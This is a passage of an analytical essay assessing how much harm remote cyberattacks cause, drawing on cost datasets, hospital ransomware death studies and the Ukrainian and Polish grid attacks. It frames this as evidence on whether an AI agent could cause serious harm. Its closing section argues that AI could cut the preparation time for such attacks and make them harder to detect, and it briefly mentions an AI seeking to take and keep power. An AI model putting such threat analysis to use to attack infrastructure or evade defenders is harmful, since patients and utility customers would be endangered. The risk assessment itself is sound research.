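Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker and doctoral candidate at the University of Kent, thinks people greatly exaggerate the economic danger of such attacks. His dataset covers the 24 events since 1998 that he counts as cyber catastrophes, meaning that they hit a significant number of victims and cost more than $800 million in 2025 dollars. He gathered 93 public estimates of their costs from 20 sources. If an event had only one estimate, he used it. If it had several, he took the average or the most credible one when they were close together, and relied on his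 own judgment of the sources when they were far apart.

His figures add up to about $356 billion over 27 years, or roughly $13 billion a year. Natural disasters cost $320 billion in 2024 alone, though Johansmeyer (2026) used $635.8 billion for that year in a January talk, *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?*, so natural disaster losses are uncertain as well. Cyber losses have also fallen. Events up to 2004 account for 82% of the total, and no event since 2009 has reached the dataset's average of $14.8 billion.

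Johansmeyer explains the difference mainly by how easily people can undo the damage. After Hurricane Ida, he wrote in War on the Rocks, there were tens of thousands of separate places to repair, and crews had trouble getting to them. Maersk's experience supports him, since recovering from a hurricane that had wrecked its cranes would have taken far longer than ten days.

In this dataset NotPetya ranks only tenth, at $13 billion in 2025 dollars. The email worms SoBig and Mydoom come first at about $73 billion each, and ILOVEYOU is fourth at $32.3 billion. These rankings are hard to believe. The US Army's recorded repair costs suggest a total nearer $1.6 billion for ILOVEYOU, and the figures for SoBig and Mydoom rely on mi2g, a consultancy that other experts accused of spreading fear. NotPetya's losses are recorded in company accounts. It may well be the costliest remote attack, but the data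 are too poor to prove it.

Johansmeyer acknowledges the problem and describes his choice of a figure for one early virus as "loosely ring-fenced guesswork". His main conclusion doesn't depend on the ranking. If the old estimates are too high, the total is even smaller compared with natural disasters.

But the total excludes attacks on a single victim, however expensive, such as those on Equifax in 2017 and Jaguar Land Rover in 2025. It also includes the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, which resulted from a faulty software update, not an attack.

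More importantly, an attack can do less damage than a hurricane and still cause serious harm. By Johansmeyer's estimates, 22 of the 24 events cost at least $1 billion. His data are a good reason to doubt that a remote attack would ruin a modern economy, but they also suggest that attackers have reached the financial threshold for catastrophic harm many times. In *State-Actor Cyber Catastrophes*, Johansmeyer attributes only $40 billion of the damage from these events to states, so most of it did not require a government.

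### The insurers' scenarios

Insurers have imagined much costlier attacks. In 2015 the insurance market Lloyd's of London published a scenario in which a cyberattack blacks out the northeastern United States, costing $243 billion to more than $1 trillion. In another scenario, from 2017, attackers disrupt a large cloud provider. Fortune (2017) reported an estimated average loss of $53 billion and a worst case of $121.4 billion, more than the cost of Hurricane Katrina. In 2023 Lloyd's described an attack on the global financial system that would cost $3.5 trillion over five years, about ten times the total in Johansmeyer's dataset.

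These scenarios are weak evidence that such attacks are possible, because they start from a successful attack and calculate what would follow. They also use different methods and count different things, so they are hard to compare, as the American Academy of Actuaries' *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* notes. Insurers have an interest in the losses looking large, since they sell protection against them. Johansmeyer has the opposite interest, since he brokers some cyber reinsurance and argues that exaggerated fears keep investors out of that market.

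Still, past losses don't set a limit on future ones. A disaster that strikes once a century on average has about a three in four chance of not appearing in a 27-year record. Some of the attacks in the record could also easily have been worse. Slammer caused flight cancellations and disabled cash machines just by flooding networks with traffic. It carried no code meant to do damage, and Moore and colleagues thought its effects would have been far more severe if it had. NotPetya spared the banks, so firms that lost money could borrow to keep going. The Federal Reserve economists warn in *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (Liberty Street Economics, 2021) that an attack that also hit the banks might have been more devastating.

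Johansmeyer accepts that something far more extreme could happen, but argues that the decline since 2007 makes it unlikely. That inference is reasonable for human attackers facing defences that have kept improving, but much weaker for a new kind of attacker, because the decline depends on the attackers as well as the defenders.

### A state team that hit its own country

In October 2020 an American grand jury charged six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Prosecutors said four of them had written parts of NotPetya, and that the conspiracy had also caused blackouts in Ukraine. No court has tested these accusations, and all six men lived in Russia, where American police couldn't arrest them.

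NotPetya is therefore weak evidence that a single agent with the skill of one capable hacker could do the same. It took several programmers, a government that protected them, and hidden access to a software supplier's systems. But the team didn't have to invent everything. The US government had built one of the attack's most powerful tools, which anyone could use after it leaked.

Even this team couldn't control what it released. The tax program selected firms that did business in Ukraine, but some of those were foreign, and the worm reached at least 64 countries. One of them was Russia, according to New Jersey Courts' *Merck & Co., Inc., et al. vs. ACE*. A government has a reason to hold back if its attack might hit its own country, and such restraint may explain some of the calm in Johansmeyer's data. An attacker who didn't care which countries suffered wouldn't have that reason to hold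 back.

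## Ransomware in hospitals: whether remote attacks kill

Prosecutors never alleged that NotPetya had killed anyone at the two American hospitals it disrupted. But criminals have attacked hospitals with ransomware often enough for researchers to look for deaths in the statistics. The best estimate is that between 2016 and 2021 these attacks killed several dozen patients on Medicare, the US public health insurance mainly for people over 65.

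### A business that profits from disruption

In a common arrangement called ransomware-as-a-service, one group writes the malicious software and others, known as affiliates, pay to use it in their own attacks. McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay describe this in *Hacked to Pieces*, a University of Minnesota working paper. Affiliates usually get in by sending deceptive emails or exploiting known vulnerabilities in common software. Like affiliates, an AI agent wouldn't need the skill to write ransomware.

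Once inside, the criminals can threaten to keep the victim's computers locked, to publish stolen data, or both. Both threats work well on hospitals, which can't safely stop work for long and hold very private information. From 2016 to 2021, criminals hit 163 of 4,531 general hospitals in the United States with ransomware, or about one in 28, according to *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack*. Victims of all kinds paid a record $1.1 billion in ransoms in 2023, according to IBM's *Change Healthcare discloses USD 22M ransomware payment*.

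### Synnovis: hospitals without blood tests

Synnovis tests blood and other samples for Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Two large London hospital trusts, King's College Hospital and Guy's and St Thomas', partly own it. On 3 June 2024 a gang called Qilin attacked it with ransomware and reportedly demanded $50 million, according to ITPro's *Thousands of procedures canceled at London hospitals*. Doctors have to put off a great deal of treatment when they can't get blood results, so the attack could delay care even though the hospitals' own computers weren't the target.

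NHS England's *Update on cyber incident* (2024) gives unvalidated figures showing that the two trusts had postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures by late September. Digital Health's *Thousands of appointments postponed since Synnovis cyber attack* (2024) lists 111 postponed cancer treatments and 46 organs diverted to other trusts in the early weeks. Because hospitals had trouble matching blood types, they used more of the blood that almost anyone can receive, and stocks fell across England. Several hospitals came close to restricting transfusions to the most critical patients.

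Recovery was much slower than at Maersk. Synnovis didn't fully restore its services until December, six months after the attack, according to NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident* (2025). It took until more than a year after the attack to work out whose data the gang had stolen and published. In June 2026 a trust in Essex became the latest to confirm that this included its patients' data, as Scroxton (2026) reported in *Scale of Synnovis breach widens as Essex NHS Trust comes forward*.

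Counts of the patients harmed by the attack vary by source and date. In November 2024 the local NHS board recorded five cases of moderate harm, 114 of low harm and none more serious. Digital Health's *Synnovis cyber attack caused two cases of severe patient harm* reports that data Bloomberg News later obtained included two cases of severe harm, meaning long-term or permanent damage. A year after the attack, managers confirmed nearly 600 incidents. Patient Safety Learning's *Nearly 200 patients harmed in major cyber attack* reports that patients were harmed in 170 of them, with one case of severe harm, 14 of moderate harm and 155 of low harm.

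King's College Hospital also investigated the unexpected death of one patient during the attack. It found several contributing factors, including "a long wait for a blood test result", according to The Record's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death, says Britain's NHS*. The hospital trust kept the other factors confidential, so outsiders can't judge how much the delay mattered. But this is about as strong as evidence for a single death gets, because the trust's investigators had reviewed the patient's care in detail and the trust had no obvious reason to exaggerate the effects of a failure at a company it partly owns.

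### Change Healthcare: money stops moving

The Change Healthcare attack did far more financial damage, although it did not affect hospitals' medical equipment. Change processes claims and payments between American health insurers and the hospitals, doctors and pharmacies they pay. Andrew Witty, chief executive of its owner, UnitedHealth Group, described the attack to Congress in May 2024.

The attack began simply on 12 February 2024, when criminals used stolen credentials to log in to a portal that staff used for remote work. The portal lacked multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone, and so makes a stolen password much less useful. UnitedHealth required this safeguard throughout the company, and Change had been advising others to use it, according to Roll Call's *Change Healthcare lacked safeguards even as it gave security advice*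 (2024). The intruders spent nine days moving through the network and copying data before they released the ransomware. Witty called this later stage "more sophisticated".

UnitedHealth paid the gang, BlackCat, a $22 million ransom. The company later estimated that the attackers had taken data on about 190 million people, more than half the US population, and that the attack had cost it around $3.1 billion in 2024. If the cost of responding and lost business count as damage, the attack passed the $1 billion threshold for catastrophic harm. The ransom was less than 1% of what the attack cost UnitedHealth, so a gang's income is a poor guide to the damage it does.

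UnitedHealth's figure also leaves out the losses of everyone who was waiting to be paid. The US government advanced $3.3 billion in emergency payments, which reached only a fraction of the affected hospitals, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. Recipients had to repay this money, so adding it to the $3.1 billion would overstate the cost. There seems to be no credible estimate of deaths from this attack. Delayed prescriptions or clinics running out of money could have harmed patients, but those effects would be very hard to trace.

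### Estimating deaths from hospital records

The published version of *Hacked to Pieces* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) is the most careful attempt to count deaths. It uses Medicare's treatment records to study 74 ransomware attacks that hit American hospitals from 2016 to 2021. In the first week of an attack, the number of patients fell by 17% to 24%, and it recovered within three weeks. According to the working paper, ambulance arrivals fell by 26% and Medicare revenue from outpatient scans by 44%.

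To find out whether patients died, the researchers focused on people who were already in hospital when the attack began, because the attack could not have influenced their admission. Hospitals under attack turn some patients away, so comparing patients admitted before and during an attack could be misleading.

But the people in a hospital on any given day are sicker, on average, than those who have recently left, because sick people stay longer. The researchers corrected for this with a second comparison, at hospitals that were not under attack. Let *A₁* be the share of patients who died in hospital among those present when an attack began, and *A₀* the share among those whose stay began and ended in the five weeks before. Let *C₁* and *C₀* be the same shares at the comparison hospitals on the same dates. The effect of the attack is then

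effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

The researchers also adjusted for age, chronic illness, intensive care and other differences between patients. They used two sets of comparison hospitals. The first was hospitals in the same state but too far away to receive the attacked hospital's patients. The second was hospitals that criminals attacked at least five weeks later, which should resemble the victims more closely.

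| Source | Comparison hospitals | Rise in deaths (percentage points) | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGlave and colleagues, working paper | same state | 0.77 | 21% |
| McGlave and colleagues, working paper | attacked later | 1.2 | 36% |
| Neprash and colleagues, published | same state, matched | 1.27 | 34% |
| Neprash and colleagues, published | attacked later | 1.40 | 38% |

The published figures imply that the death rate rose from a little under 4% to about 5%. From this increase, the researchers estimated that the attacks killed 69 to 76 Medicare patients, or about one a month, according to the review *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026).

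That range understates the statistical uncertainty. Its two ends seem to come from the two comparison groups, since dividing each number of deaths by the matching rise in the death rate gives about 5,400 patients both times. The standard errors in the published paper's appendix imply 95% confidence intervals for that rise of roughly 0.4 to 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 0.5 to 2.3 in the other. For 5,400 patients, that is about 20 to 120 deaths.

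The result also depends on some debatable choices. Matching the comparison hospitals more closely is sensible, but the same-state estimate in the working paper was only 0.77 points and narrowly missed statistical significance. In the published version, leaving out the two largest attacks hardly changes the size of the same-state estimate, but it then falls just short of significance.

In the working paper, deaths in hospital rose during attacks, but deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital didn't rise detectably. One possible explanation is that some patients who died during an attack would have died within weeks anyway. Another is that staff without working computers took longer to send dying patients home or to a hospice, so more of them died in hospital. The increase could also be real but hard to detect among the larger number of people who die within a month.

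The estimate leaves out younger patients with private insurance, older people in privately run Medicare plans, and anyone who died because an ambulance took them somewhere further away. The working paper found a death rate 13% to 15% higher among patients who arrived during the first week of an attack, but hospitals were choosing whom to admit, so it is hard to know how much of the increase the attack caused. The true number of deaths among all patients could easily be above a hundred.

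### Whether newer research agrees

Straw and colleagues, in a review published in September 2026, accept the estimate of 69 to 76 deaths without testing it independently. They gathered 59 studies from 13 countries, searched Reddit for posts by patients and health workers, and collected 316 reports of harm. These reports aren't a count of victims, because a report may describe a general problem, such as late test results, and nobody can verify most of the posts. The review is more useful for showing how attacks harm patients. In Ireland, for example, an attack interrupted cancer patients' radiotherapy, which can give a tumour time to grow back. They also link the Vastaamo extortion to one patient's suicide.

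An English study offers only weak independent evidence that ransomware kills patients. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* reports that hospitals affected by WannaCry, a ransomware worm that hit the NHS in May 2017, had a higher death rate that year than other hospitals, after adjusting for patients' expected risk. The finding was a side result of research on another subject, and a short disruption is unlikely to have changed a whole year's death rate much. Hospitals that neglected their computers may also have had other problems that raised their death rates.

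The American estimate therefore still relies on the work of one research team. Neprash is now leading a follow-up study of rural hospitals and hospitals that serve poor patients, according to *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks* (McDill, 2026).

### Why a single death is hard to attribute

A ransomware attack kills by delaying care, and the patients a delay harms most are usually those most likely to die anyway. In September 2020 an attack on Düsseldorf's university hospital forced an ambulance to take a critically ill woman to another city, and she died. German prosecutors considered a homicide case but concluded that the delay hadn't caused her death.

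A mother in Alabama sued a hospital over a 2019 attack that locked staff out of their computers for eight days. According to *Media Framing and Portrayals of Ransomware Impacts on Informatics, Employees, and Patients*, the lawsuit alleged that staff couldn't see the fetal heartbeat readings that would have led them to perform a caesarean. The baby suffered severe brain damage and died nine months later. The parties settled, so no court decided whether the attack was to blame.

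Diversion also moves harm to hospitals that were not attacked. Straw and colleagues cite a study of hospitals near an attacked one, where the share of cardiac arrest patients who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. The study was probably small, so a few deaths could change the percentage a lot. Neprash and colleagues found no clear rise in deaths at neighbouring hospitals, but they looked at patients of every kind, and cardiac arrests are too rare to affect the average much.

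Hospitals don't always look hard for harm, either. After a 2021 attack on Ireland's hospitals, health executives said they had no figures on specific harms, although scores of patients had treatment for cancer and other serious conditions postponed, according to Claims Journal (2025). Some of the health workers in the Reddit posts said they had feared losing their jobs if they reported problems.

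### A low ceiling, or attackers who weren't trying to kill

Remote attacks almost certainly kill people, but the 74 American attacks killed an average of only about one Medicare patient each. No known hospital attack has killed close to 50 people.

One reading is that this is roughly as deadly as such attacks get. Doctors and nurses switch to paper, neighbouring hospitals take the patients, and the computers come back within weeks. The gangs weren't holding back on disruption, because more disruption makes a hospital more likely to pay. If disabling a hospital's computers were enough to kill large numbers of people, one of these attacks would probably have done so by accident.

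The death toll may instead be low because the attackers weren't trying to kill anyone. Killing patients earns a ransomware gang no money and attracts police attention. In Düsseldorf, the attackers had meant to hit the university, and they handed over the decryption key when police told them they had encrypted a hospital's systems. If few skilled attackers have ever tried to cause as much harm as possible, we can't tell from past attacks how much they could cause.

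Past ransomware attacks are good evidence that locking hospital computers kills few people, whatever the attacker's motive, as long as patients can get care elsewhere. But there are few cases of attackers setting out to hurt patients directly, so the evidence about what such an attacker could do is weak.

A French case from November 2026 comes closer. An intruder got into the systems of a company that supplies refrigeration to France's national blood service and reset cold rooms at three sites to very high temperatures, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Cyber incident at blood service highlights importance of cybersecurity in healthcare* (2026). The motive isn't public. Days earlier, hackers had taken over supermarket fridges and freezers across Europe, according to CBS News' *Blood banks hit by cyberattack in France days after European freezer hacks* (2026). So the intruder may not have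 known that these rooms held blood plasma. The blood service had its own temperature alarms, and staff secured or moved the plasma before any spoiled.

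## Ukraine's power grid: physical effects and their limits

The French cold rooms are a small example of a remote attack with a physical effect. The best-documented large examples are the attacks on Ukraine's electricity grid. Russian hackers cut off power in December 2015 and December 2016, and may have done so again in October 2022. These attacks show that people can switch off an essential service remotely. They are also among the sceptics' best evidence, because power returned within about six hours in 2015 and 75 minutes in 2016.

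### December 2015

At about 3:30 p.m. on 23 December 2015, control room workers at Ukrainian electricity companies saw the cursors on their screens start to move. Intruders were using the workers' computers to open circuit breakers, the switches that connect and disconnect power lines at a substation. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) describes how the intruders also changed the passwords so that the workers couldn't log back in. The attackers hit three regional companies within half an hour, and about 225,000 customers lost power. More people than that were affected, since one customer can be a whole household or business.

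The attackers also tried to slow the repairs. According to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, which American officials based on interviews with the companies' staff, the attackers wiped computers and ruined the devices that carried commands from the control rooms to the substations. They also flooded one company's phone lines with calls and cut the backup power to a control centre. Several people operated the breakers at once.

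The attackers got in when employees opened email attachments and allowed them to run, then collected credentials. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the American electricity industry's centre for sharing information about threats, found no sign that the attackers had broken in through a software vulnerability. Most of their work was learning to operate the three companies' control systems, each of which was different. SANS and E-ISAC considered this patient study the attackers' greatest strength, and were confident that the attackers had tested their tools beforehand, probably on their own equipment.

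SANS and E-ISAC think the attackers had been inside the companies' networks for more than six months before the blackout. The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), counts 19 months for the whole operation, starting with deceptive emails to the companies in May 2014. He also reports that all three companies had discovered the intrusion months before the blackout but did nothing about it, so the attackers' success was partly luck.

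The power came back quickly because the attackers had opened the breakers without damaging them. Workers could go to the substations and close the breakers by hand, and most places had electricity again in less than six hours. But the power companies ran their networks by hand for months, because they no longer trusted their computers and the attackers had destroyed some of the remote-control equipment.

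The attack cut off an essential service to 225,000 customers, which meets the working definition of serious harm only because that definition has no minimum duration. SANS and E-ISAC rated the effect on Ukraine's power system as low. Neither they nor CISA mentions any deaths. The day was unusually mild for December, with temperatures above 10°C in much of the country, and hospitals had their own generators. The attackers may not have wanted to do much damage. Vlad Styran, a Ukrainian security expert, told Sobczak and Behr that anyone who meant to cause harm would have chosen completely different targets.

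### December 2016

Just before midnight on 17 December 2016, attackers switched off a substation near Kyiv. The GRU team responsible for this blackout and the one in 2015, which researchers call Sandworm, later released NotPetya. A program sent the commands in the 2016 attack, whereas in 2015 people had clicked on the breakers one by one. The substation had been supplying 202.9 megawatts, which Maschmeyer estimates is enough for about 600,000 Ukrainian households. The grid company had learned from the first attack and switched to manual control immediately, and power was fully restored after 75 minutes.

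The blackout was probably meant to be only the first stage. Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, re-examined the attack in 2019 and concluded that the hackers had also tried to disable protective relays. A protective relay monitors a power line and disconnects it when the current becomes dangerous, like a fuse in a house. According to SecurityWeek, Dragos researcher Joe Slowik believes the attackers hoped to cause wider outages and a destructive event.

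Sandworm's program sent the commands meant to disable the protective relays to the wrong network addresses, so the relays never received them. If the relays had stopped working, the greatest danger would have come when crews restored the power, because they would have been reconnecting lines by hand with nothing to protect the equipment from a fault. The same kind of quick manual recovery that ended Ukraine's 2015 blackout could then have caused the damage.

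Sandworm's attempt to disable the relays is documented, and Slowik inferred from it that the group planned to destroy equipment. No one outside Sandworm knows for certain, but it is hard to think of another reason to switch off protective devices during a blackout. Even a successful attack would have had limited effects. Dragos estimated in its first report, *CRASHOVERRIDE* (2017), that the program could cause outages of hours, or perhaps a few days if attackers used it at several sites, but not weeks. Dragos also warned that the program was designed to be adaptable to other countries' grids.

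### Stuxnet needed someone to carry it in

Software had destroyed industrial machinery before. Stuxnet, a program that researchers discovered in 2010, sabotaged the centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. That attack needed more than remote access, because the plant's control computers had no connection to the internet and somebody had to bring the program in on a portable device.

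Maschmeyer cites forensic evidence that Stuxnet's developers worked on it for five years. They designed it for one plant, at Natanz, but it spread to computers far away, apparently by accident, and an antivirus company in Belarus found it.

Stuxnet's target, Natanz, was unusually isolated. An electricity company can't easily cut its control rooms off from its substations, because the control rooms operate the substations' equipment remotely. This makes a power grid easier to reach than Natanz was, but the 2016 attack on Ukraine's grid showed that reaching the equipment isn't enough to damage it.

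### Three sceptics on what the attackers lacked

Several scholars had argued before the blackouts that people exaggerate what cyberattacks can do. The attacks in Ukraine support some of their claims better than others.

Thomas Rid's 2013 book *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* argues that an act of war must be violent, serve as a means to an end and have a political purpose, and that no cyberattack had met all three conditions. The blackouts fit his argument well. They probably had a political purpose, but nobody would call a few hours without electricity on a mild day violent. Rid's argument doesn't settle whether an AI agent could cause serious harm, because it is about what counts as war, and crimes and accidents can do serious harm too. An AI agent could shut down a hospital, for example, even if Rid is right about every case so far.

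Erik Gartzke argues in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) that the damage from cyberattacks doesn't last, so a country that switches off its enemy's electricity gains little unless it uses force before the lights come back on. The Ukrainian blackouts support him. Maschmeyer found no evidence that Russia coordinated either one with its military or diplomatic moves, and the electricity was back within hours. But Gartzke is writing about states that want to win something, and an attacker who only wants to cause harm doesn't need to follow up. His point applies better to an AI trying to take and keep power, because it would have to hold on to its gains while people repaired their systems.

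Jon Lindsay's *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) argues that complex sabotage takes a large organisation, with intelligence about the target, engineers who understand its machinery and somewhere to test the weapon. This argument is the most relevant to a single AI agent, because it challenges the premise that an agent with a good hacker's skill would have everything else that human attackers had. The 2015 attack supports Lindsay, because it took several operators, knowledge of three control systems and probably a collection of test equipment. But everything on his list except the test equipment is knowledge or skilled work, which an AI might be able to supply without an organisation.

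### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer's theory explains why attackers with all those resources still achieved so little. He treats hacking as a form of subversion, like planting a spy in a factory. The attacker secretly exploits a weakness in the victim's system and uses that system against the victim. This is attractive because secrecy makes retaliation less likely and using the victim's own equipment to do the damage is much cheaper than buying bombers.

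Both advantages take a lot of work. The attackers have to find a weakness that the system's designers missed, exploit it, gain control of the system, and keep that control until they have caused the effect they want. They have to do all this without anyone noticing, because a victim who notices can delete their software and close the gap. This limits three things:

- **Speed** is how long it takes from starting the operation to causing an effect.
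- **Intensity** is how severe the effect is on each target, and how many targets it reaches.
- **Control** is the attackers' command of the system they have hacked and of what happens as a result.

Improving an attack's speed, intensity or control usually makes the other two worse. Attackers who hurry have less time to study the system, so they make more mistakes and are easier to detect. A more intense attack requires deeper access or more victims, and either gives defenders more chances to notice it. Better control takes more study and often means keeping the attack small. Maschmeyer calls this a trilemma because attackers can maximise at most two of the three. A fast, intense attack will probably fail or escape the attackers' control, and a fast, controlled one will probably be too weak to matter. An attack that is both intense and controlled takes years, as Stuxnet did, which gives defenders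 more time to find it.

He tested the theory on five Russian operations against Ukraine.

| Operation | Preparation | Effect | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 2 to 3 months | Computers stopped working | Staff restored them from backups before election day |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | About 225,000 customers lost power | Power returned within six hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | One substation lost power | Power returned in 75 minutes; the attack on the relays failed |
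| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Permanent loss of data on a huge scale | It spread to dozens of countries, including Russia |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Locked data at about 200 targets | Victims could recover their data |

According to Maschmeyer, the attackers in 2015 gave up speed for greater intensity. Their control was still weak, since the companies discovered them and used a switch to restore power. In 2016 they sought more intensity by targeting the relays, which took even longer. They also had less control, because they didn't understand the equipment well enough to send it a command it would receive. NotPetya was fast and enormous, but they couldn't control where it spread.

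The pattern is suggestive, but it depends on how preparation time is counted. The 19 months for the first blackout and the 31 months for the second both start with the same emails in May 2014, so the second figure includes all the work on the first attack. The attacks were 12 months apart. If only the work done in those 12 months counts, the more ambitious attack took less time to prepare, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

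The second blackout may have cut off more electricity than the first, although it was shorter and most people were asleep. Maschmeyer, who considers it less intense in practice, puts the electricity lost in 2015 at about 0.015% of Ukraine's daily consumption, or roughly 60 megawatt-hours. Losing 202.9 megawatts for the full 75 minutes in 2016 would have come to about 250 megawatt-hours.

Control is the least clearly defined of the three. Maschmeyer judges it partly by whether the attack failed and how quickly the victim recovered, so almost any attack that falls short counts as poorly controlled, which makes the theory hard to refute. Styran gave him a simpler explanation for the 2016 attack, that the hackers were "just people" who had botched it. Maschmeyer's use of BadRabbit as an example of good control is also strange for a Russian operation, since about two thirds of its victims were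 in Russia.

The trade-offs are still real, because anyone who has to work in secret on a system they don't understand must choose between speed and care. According to a review in Lawfare, Maschmeyer's later book is more convincing as an attack on the hype about cyber power than as a general theory of subversion, which seems about right.

### The full-scale war

Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 tested the sceptics' view much more severely. Russia had been breaking into Ukrainian networks for almost a decade, and it was willing to damage civilian infrastructure, which it was also bombing. Before the invasion, some people had predicted cyberattacks so devastating that Russia might hardly need its army.

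*Cyber Conflict and Subversion in the Russia-Ukraine War* (Maschmeyer, 2024) reviews the first two years of the war. Two weeks before the invasion, Maschmeyer and Nadiya Kostyuk had predicted that cyberattacks would mostly be an annoyance, and they were largely right. Russian groups released more than 20 programs that wiped victims' data. Most of these were simple and took at most a few weeks to prepare, and they made no measurable difference to the war, though four attacks looked more serious.

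The first hit the satellite internet service of the American company Viasat as the invasion began, permanently disabling customers' modems. Ukraine's army was a customer, and early reports described a massive loss of communications. Ukraine's security services later said that the troops had used other channels and that the attack hadn't affected military operations. The attack also cut off thousands of customers elsewhere in Europe who had nothing to do with the war. The attackers had probably spent more than a year preparing it. As the trilemma would predict, the attack was intense but slow to prepare, and it caused damage that Russia had no use for.

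In March 2022 another attack cut off more than 80% of the customers of Ukrtelecom, a large internet provider, for almost 24 hours. It took only a month to prepare and harmed nobody else, so it seems to have been fast, intense and controlled at the same time. But the attackers didn't need to find a weakness in the network, because they logged in with the credentials of an employee whom the Russian army had captured in occupied territory.

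The most damaging of the four attacks hit Kyivstar, a mobile phone company, in December 2023, and millions of people lost phone service. Illia Vitiuk of the SBU, Ukraine's security service, said that Sandworm had got in through an insider and destroyed the core of the company's network. This was serious harm by the working definition, and probably more disruptive than either of the earlier blackouts. The attack is weaker evidence of what remote access alone can do, because it isn't clear whether Sandworm dealt with the insider only over the internet.

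The fourth attack again targeted the grid. Proska, Wolfram and colleagues (2023) investigated it for Mandiant, a security company owned by Google. In *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology*, they concluded that Sandworm had probably used the control system's existing functions to open a substation's breakers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian APT Sandworm Disrupted Power in Ukraine Using Novel OT Techniques*, the intruders were inside by June 2022 and caused an outage on 10 October. Two days later they wiped data to make the investigation harder. SC Magazine reports that the power was out for less than a day.

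Maschmeyer estimates that the preparation took two months, compared with 19 for the first blackout. He notes that Sandworm already knew this kind of control system from its 2016 attack, and that it would almost certainly have failed without those years of experience. This is reasonable, but it means that practice made the group much faster without making the attack less ambitious. Maschmeyer himself says the trade-offs between speed, intensity and control hold only for attackers at a given level of skill. An attacker who becomes more skilled can get more of all three.

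### Hackers and missiles on the same grid

The October 2022 attack also comes closest to a direct comparison between hacking and bombing. Russia was firing missiles at Ukraine's electricity system at the same time, which left millions of people without power. Victor Zhora, then a senior Ukrainian cyber defence official, told Maschmeyer it was unclear whether the hackers had caused an outage at all, because the strikes had unbalanced the whole grid. If they did cause one, it was too small to measure next to the damage from the missiles.

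Missiles do more damage because they destroy equipment. A crew can close an open breaker within minutes of reaching it, but a burnt-out transformer has to be replaced, and a large one can take many months to arrive. Missiles also don't depend on secrecy. Russia can fire more the next day even though the defenders know exactly where the last ones hit, whereas hackers usually have to start again once their victim has found them.

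This strongly supports Gartzke's argument. The attacks on Viasat and the grid coincided with the use of force, as he thought cyberattacks would have to in order to be useful, and even then they added nothing measurable. The war is weaker evidence against the idea that an AI agent could cause serious harm. Kyivstar's customers lost an essential service whether or not it helped Russia to win, and a cyberattack can cause serious harm even if missiles would do far more damage.

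### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, attackers tried something similar in Poland, which isn't at war. They struck more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency response team, describes the attacks as coordinated and analyses two data-wiping programs the attackers used.

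*Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the attacks disrupted communications, but that the wind and solar farms kept generating electricity and the heating plant kept supplying heat. The attacks came during severe winter weather, so a long heating failure could have endangered many more people than Ukraine's 2015 blackout, which happened on a mild day.

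The campaign was also larger than it first appeared. In August, CERT Polska (2026) revealed that the attackers had targeted a second heat and power plant that December. They used a route investigators had never seen before, through a private section of a mobile phone network. The investigation took more than three months, so public counts of such attacks can be out of date.

According to The Hacker News (2026), CERT Polska blamed a group with links to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos attributed the attacks with moderate confidence to a different group. The attackers could reach dozens of sites on the same day. Wind and solar farms are scattered and often have no staff, so their owners run them over networks, which gives a remote attacker many more ways in than a traditional power station would. But wind turbines can keep turning without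 a network connection, so the attacks reached many sites and had very little effect on power generation.

### Defenders, missiles and restraint

Russia's results may not be the most that a remote attacker could achieve, partly because Ukraine was unusually well prepared. Maschmeyer thinks the skills its defenders acquired during almost a decade of attacks may be the main reason nothing worse happened. They also had help from abroad long before the invasion. Within weeks of the first blackout, an American team was in Ukraine working with the power companies and the government.

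SANS and E-ISAC noted that none of the methods used in 2015 was specific to Ukraine, although the effects might differ elsewhere. Other countries have had less practice at recovering from such attacks, and the effects there could easily be worse. Ukraine's power companies had staff who knew how to operate their Soviet-era equipment by hand. A company that had automated its substations and let those workers go might need much longer than six hours to restore power.

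Missiles did most of the damage partly because Russia chose to use them. A government that can hit a power station with a missile has little reason to spend two years learning how to damage it with software. An AI agent with only remote access wouldn't have that choice, and might put much more effort into hacking. But it would also lack the other resources that made Russia's hacking work, such as an army that could capture a telecoms employee.

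The hackers seem to have held back even in this war. None of the 20 or more data-wiping programs spread out of control as NotPetya had. Maschmeyer thinks their makers prevented this on purpose, which made the attacks somewhat less intense.

### Where AI could replace skilled labour

A shortage of people with enough knowledge caused much of the attackers' delay. By Maschmeyer's count, Sandworm needed another 14 months after reaching the control systems to learn how to operate them. This work was mostly reading, watching and working things out, which an AI agent might do faster. Maschmeyer also notes that long preparation by highly skilled people is expensive, and that the cost is hardest to justify for attacks with physical effects. If AI agents made this labour cheaper, more targets would be worth attacking.

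Faster preparation could also improve control. Defenders have 19 months to find intruders who stay that long. An agent that could learn the same system just as well in a week would run less risk of discovery. A careful check might also have caught the wrong addresses that ruined the attack on the relays.

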